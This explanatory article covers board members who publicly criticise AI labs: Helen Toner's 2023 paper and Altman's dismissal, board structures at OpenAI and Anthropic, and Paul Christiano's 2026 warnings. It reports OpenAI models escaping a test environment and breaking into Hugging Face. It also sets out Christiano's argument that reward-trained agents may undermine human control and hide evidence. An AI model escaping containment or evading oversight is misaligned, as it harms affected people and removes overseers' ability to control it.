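# Public criticism of AI labs by their own board members

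## What does a lab's board do, and who counts as a critic from inside it?

AI labs are companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Like other companies, they answer to boards of directors, and sometimes a director publicly criticises the lab or its industry. The two best-known cases both come from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board in October 2023 when she co-wrote a paper that compared the company unfavourably with a rival. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, publicly warned about the whole industry when he joined the board in September 2026. How much weight such criticism deserves depends partly on what the director can see and decide, and on who can remove them.

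### What a board decides

A company's board chooses the chief executive, supervises their work and can dismiss them. It also votes on the largest transactions, such as a sale of the company or a new issue of shares. The chief executive and other managers hire staff and run the business. The board does not normally decide which model to train next or when to release a product, though one board committee at OpenAI can stop a release.

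Directors in turn answer to the people who elect them. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the American default is that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Directors also often receive part of their pay in shares. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concluded that these arrangements push directors towards the stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed the default, in quite different ways.

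Directors learn things that outsiders do not, because they receive papers before meetings, hear the executives report and can question them. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, revealed some of this inside knowledge when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had led to delays many other times. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), from a coalition that monitors OpenAI's nonprofit obligations, quotes this testimony and says the public still lacks details of when and why the committee stepped in.

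A board seat does not guarantee full knowledge of the lab, because directors get most of their information from management. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier containment failures.

Fiduciary duty is a director's legal duty to act with care and loyalty. Care means, roughly, informing oneself properly before deciding, and loyalty means putting the organisation's interests ahead of one's own. Those interests depend on the kind of organisation. In an ordinary company, they are ultimately the stockholders' financial interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) also weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and a public purpose written into its charter, as lawyers who advised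 Anthropic explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). A nonprofit has no stockholders, so its directors owe their duty to its mission and the public it serves.

### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells the products. Each has its own board. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the for-profit's shares after a restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock rather than from its 26% stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which cleared the way for the restructuring, the Foundation's board alone appoints the directors of OpenAI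 Group PBC, and it can remove them.

Eleven people sit on the Foundation's board, and nine of them are also directors of OpenAI Group PBC:

- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards
- Sam Altman, the chief executive
- Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman
- David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, two heads of banks whose appointment the OpenAI Foundation announced in July 2026

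In late October 2026, when critics of OpenAI published *OpenAI Report Card*, Kolter and Christiano were the only directors who sat on the Foundation's board alone. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records that Delaware's attorney general secured a minimum of two such directors. OpenAI reached that number about six weeks before the deadline.

*OpenAI Report Card* calls the overlap a structural conflict of interest because the same nine people must put a charitable mission first and also seek a higher valuation for the business. OpenAI says it chose the arrangement to avoid fragmented governance. The legal conflict is narrower than the report's wording suggests, at least on safety. The memorandum commits OpenAI to a charter under which the for-profit's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they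 decide safety and security issues. But OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain points out, so outsiders can't tell how many decisions the rule covers.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. Under the California Attorney General's agreement, it effectively has the right to approve the for-profit's actions on safety. It can order safeguards, including a halt to a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. But its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to helping the Foundation oversee the company.

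The committee's chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group PBC. Kolter, the chair, attends that board's meetings as an observer, so he sees the papers and hears the discussion but has no vote. He is entitled to all the information the for-profit's directors regularly receive, plus anything further they get on AI safety and security. The OpenAI Foundation says Christiano is also an observer, but the memorandum specifies access rights only for the chair.

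### Anthropic and the listed companies

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of its seven directors, and stockholders elect the other three by general vote (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*, citing the final prospectus).

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which offered its shares to the public, describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote and is held by an entity the seven co-founders own. The public's shares, however many there are, split the other 49.9%, and Anthropic told buyers that they generally could not affect the election of directors "regardless of how they vote". *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026)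 describes one exception, in which the co-founders' share follows the split among the public's votes if most of the co-founders cannot agree. A director who embarrassed Anthropic would therefore have little to fear from outside shareholders and would depend on the Trust or the co-founders to keep the seat.

Six people sat on Anthropic's board in early October 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter then in force, lists Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred shareholders elected. The Trust's directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The Trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

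When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board. Without Kreps, they were only three of the six directors, and under that charter the chief executive could break a tie.

Executives also have a strong role in running the board. Daniela Amodei chairs it and sits on its nominating and governance committee, where Nasdaq's rules would normally allow only independent directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". Narasimhan and Liddell make up the committee on safety and risk.

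The trustees are not directors. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, names four: Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive who chairs the Trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs, who joined in October 2026. A fifth seat became vacant in August when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive. Trustees hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) stressed when Bernanke joined, and they choose their own successors. They advise the company's leaders on major decisions and receive advance notice of certain actions, but they have no vote on the board. On loops's reading of the charter, a Trust that disliked a decision would have to act through the directors it elects.

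Alphabet (the parent of Google DeepMind), Microsoft and Meta are ordinary listed companies by comparison. Shareholders elect the whole board, and none of the three has a nonprofit parent or a trust that picks directors. At Alphabet and Meta, though, the founders hold shares with extra votes and can decide the outcome. Multiple share classes are fairly common in the industry, and 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had them, according to figures that Lichtenberg cites. A listed company must report a director's departure to the US securities regulator, along with any disagreement behind it. That rule now covers Anthropic but not OpenAI, which is still private.

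### Positions and targets

A board acts by vote, and under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic, a decision normally requires a majority of the directors present at a valid meeting. A director speaking alone cannot bind the company or give orders to its managers, and readers cannot be certain from one director's statement what the others think. At OpenAI, Toner's paper of October 2023 was the opinion of one director out of six. The board itself acted the following month, when it voted to dismiss Altman, removing him from his job for five days.

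People who criticise a lab from inside stand at very different distances from that vote.

| Position | Votes on the board? | Sees board papers? | Who can end the role? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sitting director | Yes | Yes | Whoever controls the seat |
| Director who resigns and then speaks | Not after leaving | Up to the departure | Nobody: the critic has already left |
| Former director who speaks later | No | Only older ones | Nobody |
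| Executive who is also a director | Yes | Yes, and helps prepare them | The board controls the job; the seat's electors control the seat |
| Board observer | No | Yes, within agreed limits | Whoever granted the right to attend |
| Trustee | No | What the company must or chooses to share | The other trustees, at the yearly renewal |
| Outside adviser | No | What the company chooses to share | The company |
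| Employee | No | Rarely | Management |

A public resignation is a departure with a public statement of disagreement. It differs from later criticism by a former director because the person gives up the seat to make the point. Many departures are not public resignations in this sense. For instance, loops presumes that Kreps left Anthropic's board over a conflict of interest, which would mean his departure was not a criticism.

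Warnings from executives who are also directors are hard to call dissent. When Dario Amodei or Sam Altman warns about the dangers of AI, he has a vote on the board and better information than almost anyone, but he also runs the company and could change what it does. Employees, by contrast, may know more than any director about a particular model and have no say over its release. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible development, belongs in this group. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) mentions his departure alongside Christiano's appointment.

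One person can also hold several of these positions, at once or in turn. Christiano is a voting member of the Foundation's board and a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group PBC, and in 2023 he was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. Toner was a director when her paper appeared and has spoken about OpenAI as a former director since November 2023.

Critics also differ in their target, which may be their own company, a rival or the whole industry. Criticizing one's own company is the riskiest, because it often offends the people who control the critic's board seat. Criticizing a rival is much less risky and may even help the critic's own company, so it is weaker evidence of independence. Criticism of the industry falls between the two, and its wording can determine how far it applies to the critic's own lab. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) named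 OpenAI among the companies not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also wrote that his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular". This is best read as criticism of the industry, including his own lab. Toner's paper is also hard to classify by target, since it criticized her own company partly by praising the restraint of its rival Anthropic.

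## What happened when Helen Toner criticised OpenAI while on its board?

In October 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. Toner was CSET's director of strategy and an OpenAI director. Within weeks, Sam Altman had complained about the paper, senior people at OpenAI had discussed removing Toner, and the board had dismissed Altman. He returned five days later, and Toner lost her seat.

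### The passages on OpenAI

"Decoding Intentions" is mostly about how governments and companies can make their intentions in AI believable, so that rivals do not misread one another and escalate by accident. It recommends costly signals, meaning statements or actions that would harm the sender if it went back on them. Its three case studies cover military AI, democratic governments' commitments to civil liberties and privacy, and companies that release large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The criticism of OpenAI appears only in the last of these. The executive summary does not name OpenAI, Anthropic or ChatGPT, and much of its advice is for policymakers, who might, for instance, build costly signals into their tabletop exercises.

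The case study on companies compares two decisions. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it published a "system card", a document that describes a model's risks and how the company tested for them. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similar.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote that researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks had welcomed the system card. They thought it had been less effective as a wider sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier overshadowed it. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a fairly inconspicuous "research preview". It ran on GPT-3.5, which other OpenAI customers already used widely, and the authors presumed that this was why OpenAI had not published such detailed safety tests for it.

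But the launch alarmed competitors, who tried to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews. Google, for example, created a fast-track "green lane" for releasing products. The authors thought this looked "strikingly similar" to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. They also listed other people's complaints about ChatGPT and GPT-4, over copyright, the working conditions of data annotators, and "jailbreaks" that let users get past the safety controls.

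"Decoding Intentions" treated Anthropic more favourably than OpenAI. It said that by delaying the release of its chatbot, Claude, Anthropic had shown a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". It argued that the gesture was credible because Anthropic might lose revenue by waiting.

This is criticism, though fairly indirect. Toner and her co-authors did not call ChatGPT or GPT-4 unsafe, and they mainly criticised the launch for what it had led other companies to do. The events they discussed were public, so Toner did not need to use anything she had learned as a board member. Still, a sitting director had put her name to a comparison that made OpenAI look less responsible than its main rival.

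### Altman's complaint and the attempt to remove Toner

According to a New York Times report that November by Metz, Mickle and Isaac, Altman met Toner a few weeks before his dismissal. He objected that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's approach. In a later email to colleagues, which the Times saw, he said he had reprimanded her. He called the paper dangerous to the company, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection regulator, was investigating OpenAI over the data behind its technology. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote.

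Toner defended the paper as academic work on how hard it is for the public to understand the intentions of the countries and companies developing AI. But she told the board that she wished she had phrased things better, and explained that she had written for academics and had not expected a wider readership. Some executives answered that everything to do with OpenAI ends up in the press. Altman was not satisfied, and told colleagues that he and Toner were not "on the same page" about the damage.

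Sam Altman had some reason to worry. Toner had written as a CSET researcher, but few readers would separate that role from her seat on OpenAI's board, and a regulator could easily assume that a director's criticism was based on inside knowledge.

Senior OpenAI leaders, including Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a director, then discussed whether to remove Toner from the board. Three of the six directors worked for OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president and board chair. The three outsiders were Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Removing Toner would have given OpenAI's executives a majority of three to two.

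As chief executive, Altman was free to argue that Toner should leave the board, but the serious allegation is that he misled other directors while doing so. Toner made it publicly in May 2024, when she said that after the paper came out Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted that this matched earlier reporting by the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* summarises a similar account that Charles Duhigg of the New Yorker got from a source familiar with the events, in which Altman set directors against one another to force Toner out.

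*New report illuminates why OpenAI board said Altman "was not consistently candid"* also relates the account from Altman's side in Duhigg's reporting, which is that he was "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but was not trying to manipulate anyone. In both accounts, he wanted Toner gone. They differ over whether he knowingly gave directors a false picture. The evidence on this point is weaker than for the email, because it comes from Toner, who was the target, and from people the reporters did not name.

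### The dismissal and Altman's return

On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever read Altman a statement over a video call, telling him he was fired. Brockman chaired the board but was not invited to the meeting where the others made the decision. OpenAI (2023) announced the same day that a review by the board had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board's work. The announcement gave no example of anything he had hidden or misstated, and did not mention Toner's paper. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chair, and he then resigned from the company in protest.

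A few hours later, OpenAI's executives confronted the remaining directors on another call. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them that they were endangering the company's future and so failing in their responsibilities. Toner disagreed, saying that the board's mission was to make sure AI benefits all of humanity and that even the destruction of the company could be consistent with that. Her answer was unlikely to reassure employees, but it had a basis in OpenAI's structure at the time. According to the company's website, directors owed their fiduciary duty to "humanity, not OpenAI investors".

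The directors lost support over the weekend, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. On Sunday, Brockman's wife, Anna, urged Sutskever at the office to change his mind. Hours later he signed the employees' letter demanding that the independent directors resign, and early on Monday he posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. By late Tuesday, 21 November, Altman had a deal to return.

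Altman formally returned as CEO on 29 November, Fortune (2023) reported. In a message to staff, which OpenAI published, he thanked D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner for working with him on a solution and wrote that he had "zero ill will" towards Sutskever. Microsoft gained the right to send a board observer. Altman did not rejoin the board until the following March.

| Date | OpenAI's directors |
| --- | --- |
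| Early November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner |
| After the vote of 17 November | D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner |
| 29 November 2023 | Bret Taylor (chair), Larry Summers, D'Angelo |
| March 2024 | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo, Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo |

Of the four directors who dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept a seat. Taylor had been co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Summers was a former US Treasury secretary.

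### Did the paper cause the dismissal?

Because the board did not explain why it dismissed Altman, some coverage pointed to the dispute over the paper. Futurism, drawing on the New York Times report, wrote that this conflict seemed to have been the main catalyst. Toner rejected that account in May 2024, telling the TED AI Show podcast that the press had "way overplayed" the paper. She said the trouble over it came only in late October, when the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about dismissing Altman.

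Toner has an interest in saying so, because the board would look foolish if it had sacked its chief executive over one member's hurt feelings. But much other evidence supports her claim.

The directors' distrust of Altman had built up over at least a year. Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey traced some of it in a book about OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from the book, recounts that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft began testing an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without the committee's formal approval, according to another summary of the extract, TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025).

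The directors had also fought over who should join them. Three members left during 2023: Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. The remaining six vetted four candidates for one of the seats but could not agree on any. According to TBPN Digest, Toner and McCauley felt they lacked the technical depth to judge the models' risks and wanted an AI safety expert on the board. Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked the candidates, including Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and the deadlock lasted a year. An attempt to remove Toner during this fight would have looked to the outsiders like a bid for control of the board, whatever Altman thought of her paper.

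Sutskever's role is the strongest evidence that the paper was not the main cause of the dismissal. The outsiders had three of the six votes and could not be sure of a majority without him. He had no quarrel with Altman over the paper, and had joined the discussion about removing Toner. His complaints were about management. That autumn he was upset that Altman had promoted another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, to director of research. He told fellow directors that this fitted a long-running pattern in which Altman pitted employees against one another or promised the same resources to two executives. He compiled his evidence in PDFs and sent them to Toner. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, he said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. His concerns therefore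 began well before *Decoding Intentions* was published.

OpenAI researchers may have tried to get Altman removed even earlier. Three people told Metz and colleagues that a senior scientist who left to found Anthropic had gone to the board with other researchers in 2021 to seek his removal. Anthropic says that nobody tried to oust Altman when its founders left.

The paper did matter in a narrower way, because of how Altman responded to it. Toner described his conduct afterwards as one more example that "really damaged our ability to trust him". His conduct was recent and concerned the directors personally, and they could check what he had told each of them by comparing notes. It also gave them a reason to hurry, because the outside directors stood to lose a third of their votes. The board would probably have moved against Altman eventually without the paper, though perhaps not in mid-November.

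Toner has consistently said that the dismissal was not a dispute about how dangerous OpenAI's products were. In her first interview, with the Wall Street Journal in December 2023, she declined to give details but said that the decision was not about AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reported. She said the aim had been to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission. She also accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" during the five days to try to make her restore Altman.

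### The WilmerHale review

The settlement included an independent review of what had happened. A committee of Taylor and Summers oversaw it and hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, and went through more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024.

The lawyers found that Altman was dismissed because trust between him and the board had broken down. They found that the decision was not prompted by concerns about product safety or security, the pace of research, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors, customers and partners. They judged that the directors' public statement of 17 November had accurately described the decision and the reasons for it. The directors had believed that removing Altman would ease management problems, and had not foreseen that it would destabilise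 OpenAI. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

WilmerHale was more critical of how the board had dismissed Altman. It found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning the people most affected, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer its concerns. The lawyers concluded that the board had been within its rights to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

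The review cleared the former directors on their honesty and their legal authority, but it also found that nothing Altman did required his dismissal. Based on the review, the new board endorsed his rehiring, reinstated him as a director and expressed full confidence in him and Brockman. It also adopted new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers.

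The summary does not settle the question that mattered most to Toner, whether Altman had misled the board. The finding that the statement of 17 November gave the directors' true reasons means that they sincerely thought him less than candid, but they could have been mistaken. The summary also does not mention *Decoding Intentions* or the attempt to remove Toner. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the two directors who oversaw the work had joined the board under the same deal that brought Altman back. None of this shows that WilmerHale made a mistake, but it limits how much an outsider can conclude from the few paragraphs that OpenAI chose to release.

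### What Toner and McCauley said after leaving

Toner and McCauley said little in detail for six months. On 26 May 2024, they published an article in The Economist. They stood by Altman's dismissal, citing his "long-standing patterns of behaviour", which they said had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols. They also repeated the charge that he had fostered a "toxic culture of lying". They concluded that AI companies cannot govern themselves and that governments have to regulate them. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported that they had become more pessimistic since leaving because Altman had returned to the board and senior safety staff had left.

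Two days later the TED AI Show released its interview with Toner, in which she finally gave examples. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. Her examples are not all equally strong:

- **ChatGPT.** The board had no advance notice of the launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. This sounds damning in hindsight, but OpenAI expected a quiet research preview, and customers had been using the underlying model for months. It was a failure to inform the board, and on its own a modest one.
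- **The OpenAI Startup Fund.** Altman did not tell the board that he owned this investment fund, while he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. This too was an omission, but a more serious one, because the board needed to know which of its members were independent.
- **Safety processes.** On several occasions, Toner said, Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, so that directors could not tell how well these worked. She named no particular case on the podcast. The GPT-4 approvals in Hagey's book would fit the description.
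- **The paper.** Altman lied to other directors to get her removed. Of the four, this is the plainest accusation of deliberate deceit.

She also said that two executives came to the board in October 2023, said they could not trust Altman, and described "psychological abuse". They brought screenshots and other documents, though they later tried to take back some of their statements. Toner added that Altman could give an innocent-sounding explanation for any single incident, but that after years of this, all four directors concluded that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024).

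A pattern like this is hard to convey to outsiders, who hear the incidents one at a time and can excuse each of them. That helps to explain why the announcement in November 2023 persuaded so few people. Toner said the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers because they expected Altman to fight them if he learned of their plans. This may account for their silence before 17 November, but it does not explain why they told staff so little afterwards, when they had discussed the matter for weeks and had documents in hand.

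Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist on 30 May. They did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims about events at OpenAI, and they relied heavily on WilmerHale's review. The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* recounts their argument that the review had shown that safety concerns did not make a change of leadership necessary, and that Toner and McCauley had taken part in it. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) quotes them as calling Altman "highly forthcoming" in their own experience. The two sides differed less on policy. Taylor and Summers agreed that AI needs effective regulation and said that OpenAI was talking to governments about it.

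Taylor and Summers had dealt with Altman only since his return, when he had every reason to be open with a new board, so their experience is little evidence of how he treated the old one. Their reply about safety also misses part of the complaint. Toner and McCauley argued that they could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety procedures, not that they had dismissed him because a product was dangerous. A finding of "loss of trust" is compatible with their argument.

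In a separate response to the podcast, Taylor said he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues" and pointed out that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. He did not contest her examples one by one.

### The testimony in Musk's lawsuit

Two years later, several of the people involved testified in a lawsuit brought by Musk, an OpenAI co-founder. He had sued the company, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed OpenAI's nonprofit purpose. The trial opened in April 2026 in a federal court in Oakland, California. OpenAI argued that Musk mainly wanted to damage a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

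According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk's lawyers cited testimony from Toner, Sutskever and Murati while cross-examining Altman. They raised the events of 2023, which were not the subject of the case, to make jurors distrust him. The jury therefore heard about the old board from a party with a strong motive to show Altman at his worst.

According to Particle.news' *Musk v. Altman Trial Puts OpenAI’s Mission, Money, and Leadership*, former directors and executives testified that the board had dismissed Altman for a lack of candour. The ChatGPT launch came up again, as did a dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, had gone through an internal safety review. This was a more specific complaint about safety processes than Toner had made on the podcast.

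Murati's evidence carries particular weight because she had no seat on the board and was hardly an ally of the directors. They made her interim chief executive, but she soon moved to rehire Altman. In recorded testimony that the court heard on 6 May 2026, she said her concern had been about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she also described him as creating chaos and as deceptive at times with her and others. Her account is close to what Sutskever had told the board about Altman in 2023, and to what Toner alleged about the attempt to remove her. It doesn't prove that Altman lied to directors about Toner in October 2023, but it makes the former directors' general complaint harder to dismiss as a later invention, since a senior executive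 who had worked with Altman every day described the same habit.

Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman on 18 May 2026, when Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory jury's verdict and dismissed his claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) put the sum at stake at $150 billion. Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's turn from charity to business, so the verdict did not decide whether Altman had misled the board in 2023. Musk had also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, but both stayed.

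## What has Paul Christiano said about OpenAI since joining its board?

On 9 September 2026, the day the OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment to the board, Paul Christiano published a statement saying that the whole AI industry, including OpenAI, was falling short on safety. In November he went further and said that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect the algorithms from theft. He was still a director in early December, and OpenAI does not seem to have responded publicly.

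### The appointment

From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and then ran AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. When he was appointed to the board, he was a senior technical adviser at the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models for the US government.

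He also joined the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. He is only an observer at OpenAI Group PBC, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both of OpenAI's boards.

Christiano's government job created a conflict of interest. In a footnote to its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation said that as a government adviser he would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Recusal from all evaluations is sensible, since a director of one lab could also help it by judging a rival's model harshly. The announcement includes no limit on what he may say publicly about OpenAI.

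Christiano also posted his statement on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, as *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. Readers there asked whether he had signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, when he left OpenAI in 2021. He confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which contained one, and that he had never addressed the matter publicly. He explained how this had come about and gave a timeline. One reader had taken his silence as a sign that he might not blow the whistle when it mattered, while another found the explanation reasonable.

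Readers also asked about money because, by one account, the agreement let OpenAI wipe out the value of a former employee's shares if the employee admitted to signing it. Christiano disagreed with that account's legal and practical analysis. He said he had held no OpenAI shares when he joined the government and still held none. That rules out this kind of pressure on him today, but not in the years just after he left OpenAI. It is fair to count his five years of silence about the agreement against him when judging whether he would speak up as a director.

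### The statement of 9 September

Christiano wrote that there was now a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" over AI in the very near term. He argued that AI systems might soon be able to do all the research needed to build better ones. OpenAI had predicted that this might happen within 18 months, and his own guess ranged from several months to several years. After that, each improvement in training would produce more and better automated researchers, which could make the next improvement faster. He thought, with much uncertainty, that this feedback might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. If so, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the field had made in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

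The danger comes from labs training AI agents by rewarding them for results. An agent trained to get as much reward as possible could learn to undermine human control and hide the evidence. Researchers had long considered this possible in theory, and Christiano wrote that recent incidents suggested it was more than theoretical. He expects humans to permanently lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if companies build it without better alignment, and most people could then die.

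In a footnote, he estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He presented these figures as subjective beliefs that show roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and said he did not claim to have a model that "produces precise or stable estimates".

Christiano said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. These statements are compatible, because he can believe that every lab's precautions are inadequate without judging whether OpenAI's are better or worse than its rivals'. But the first statement is hardly neutral, because the committee he was joining is responsible for reducing this risk at OpenAI.

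The rest of the statement was friendlier. He said he was joining because OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and that he was encouraged by how seriously the board and the company's leaders took these issues. He thought governments would eventually have to coordinate, but that developers could do a lot on their own by improving their safeguards, slowing down where necessary, sharing evidence about risks and working towards common standards. He also asked the world to judge OpenAI and other developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard by which his own presence on the board shouldn't be treated as evidence that OpenAI is safe.

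Christiano's views also did not differ much from OpenAI's public position. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published an essay on similar dangers a few days earlier, and Christiano wrote that it resonated with him. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki expects AI to begin improving itself within a few years and thinks no one is prepared for the consequences. Pachocki also said that OpenAI would hold back further scaling as needed but could not solve the problem alone.

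### The lecture and interviews in November

On 10 November, Christiano opened the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto, hosted by the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. This ranks AI above any other single cause, such as cancer, but it could be true even if most people in the room eventually die of something else.

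Christiano also said the last three to six months had been extremely alarming to people who followed the field closely. He thought they had seen roughly what one might expect "shortly before something really bad would happen". The lecture covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and the need for some way to slow or stop AI development.

His most specific criticism, which did not single out OpenAI, came in a podcast interview on 16 November, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three unless the industry slowed down, and he doubted that current methods could control it. He thought that no single approach to alignment had better than even odds of working, and that the hope was for AI systems to find a solution while they were rapidly improving. He also thought that risk assessment and governance were probably "not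 mature enough to notice" when things began to go wrong.

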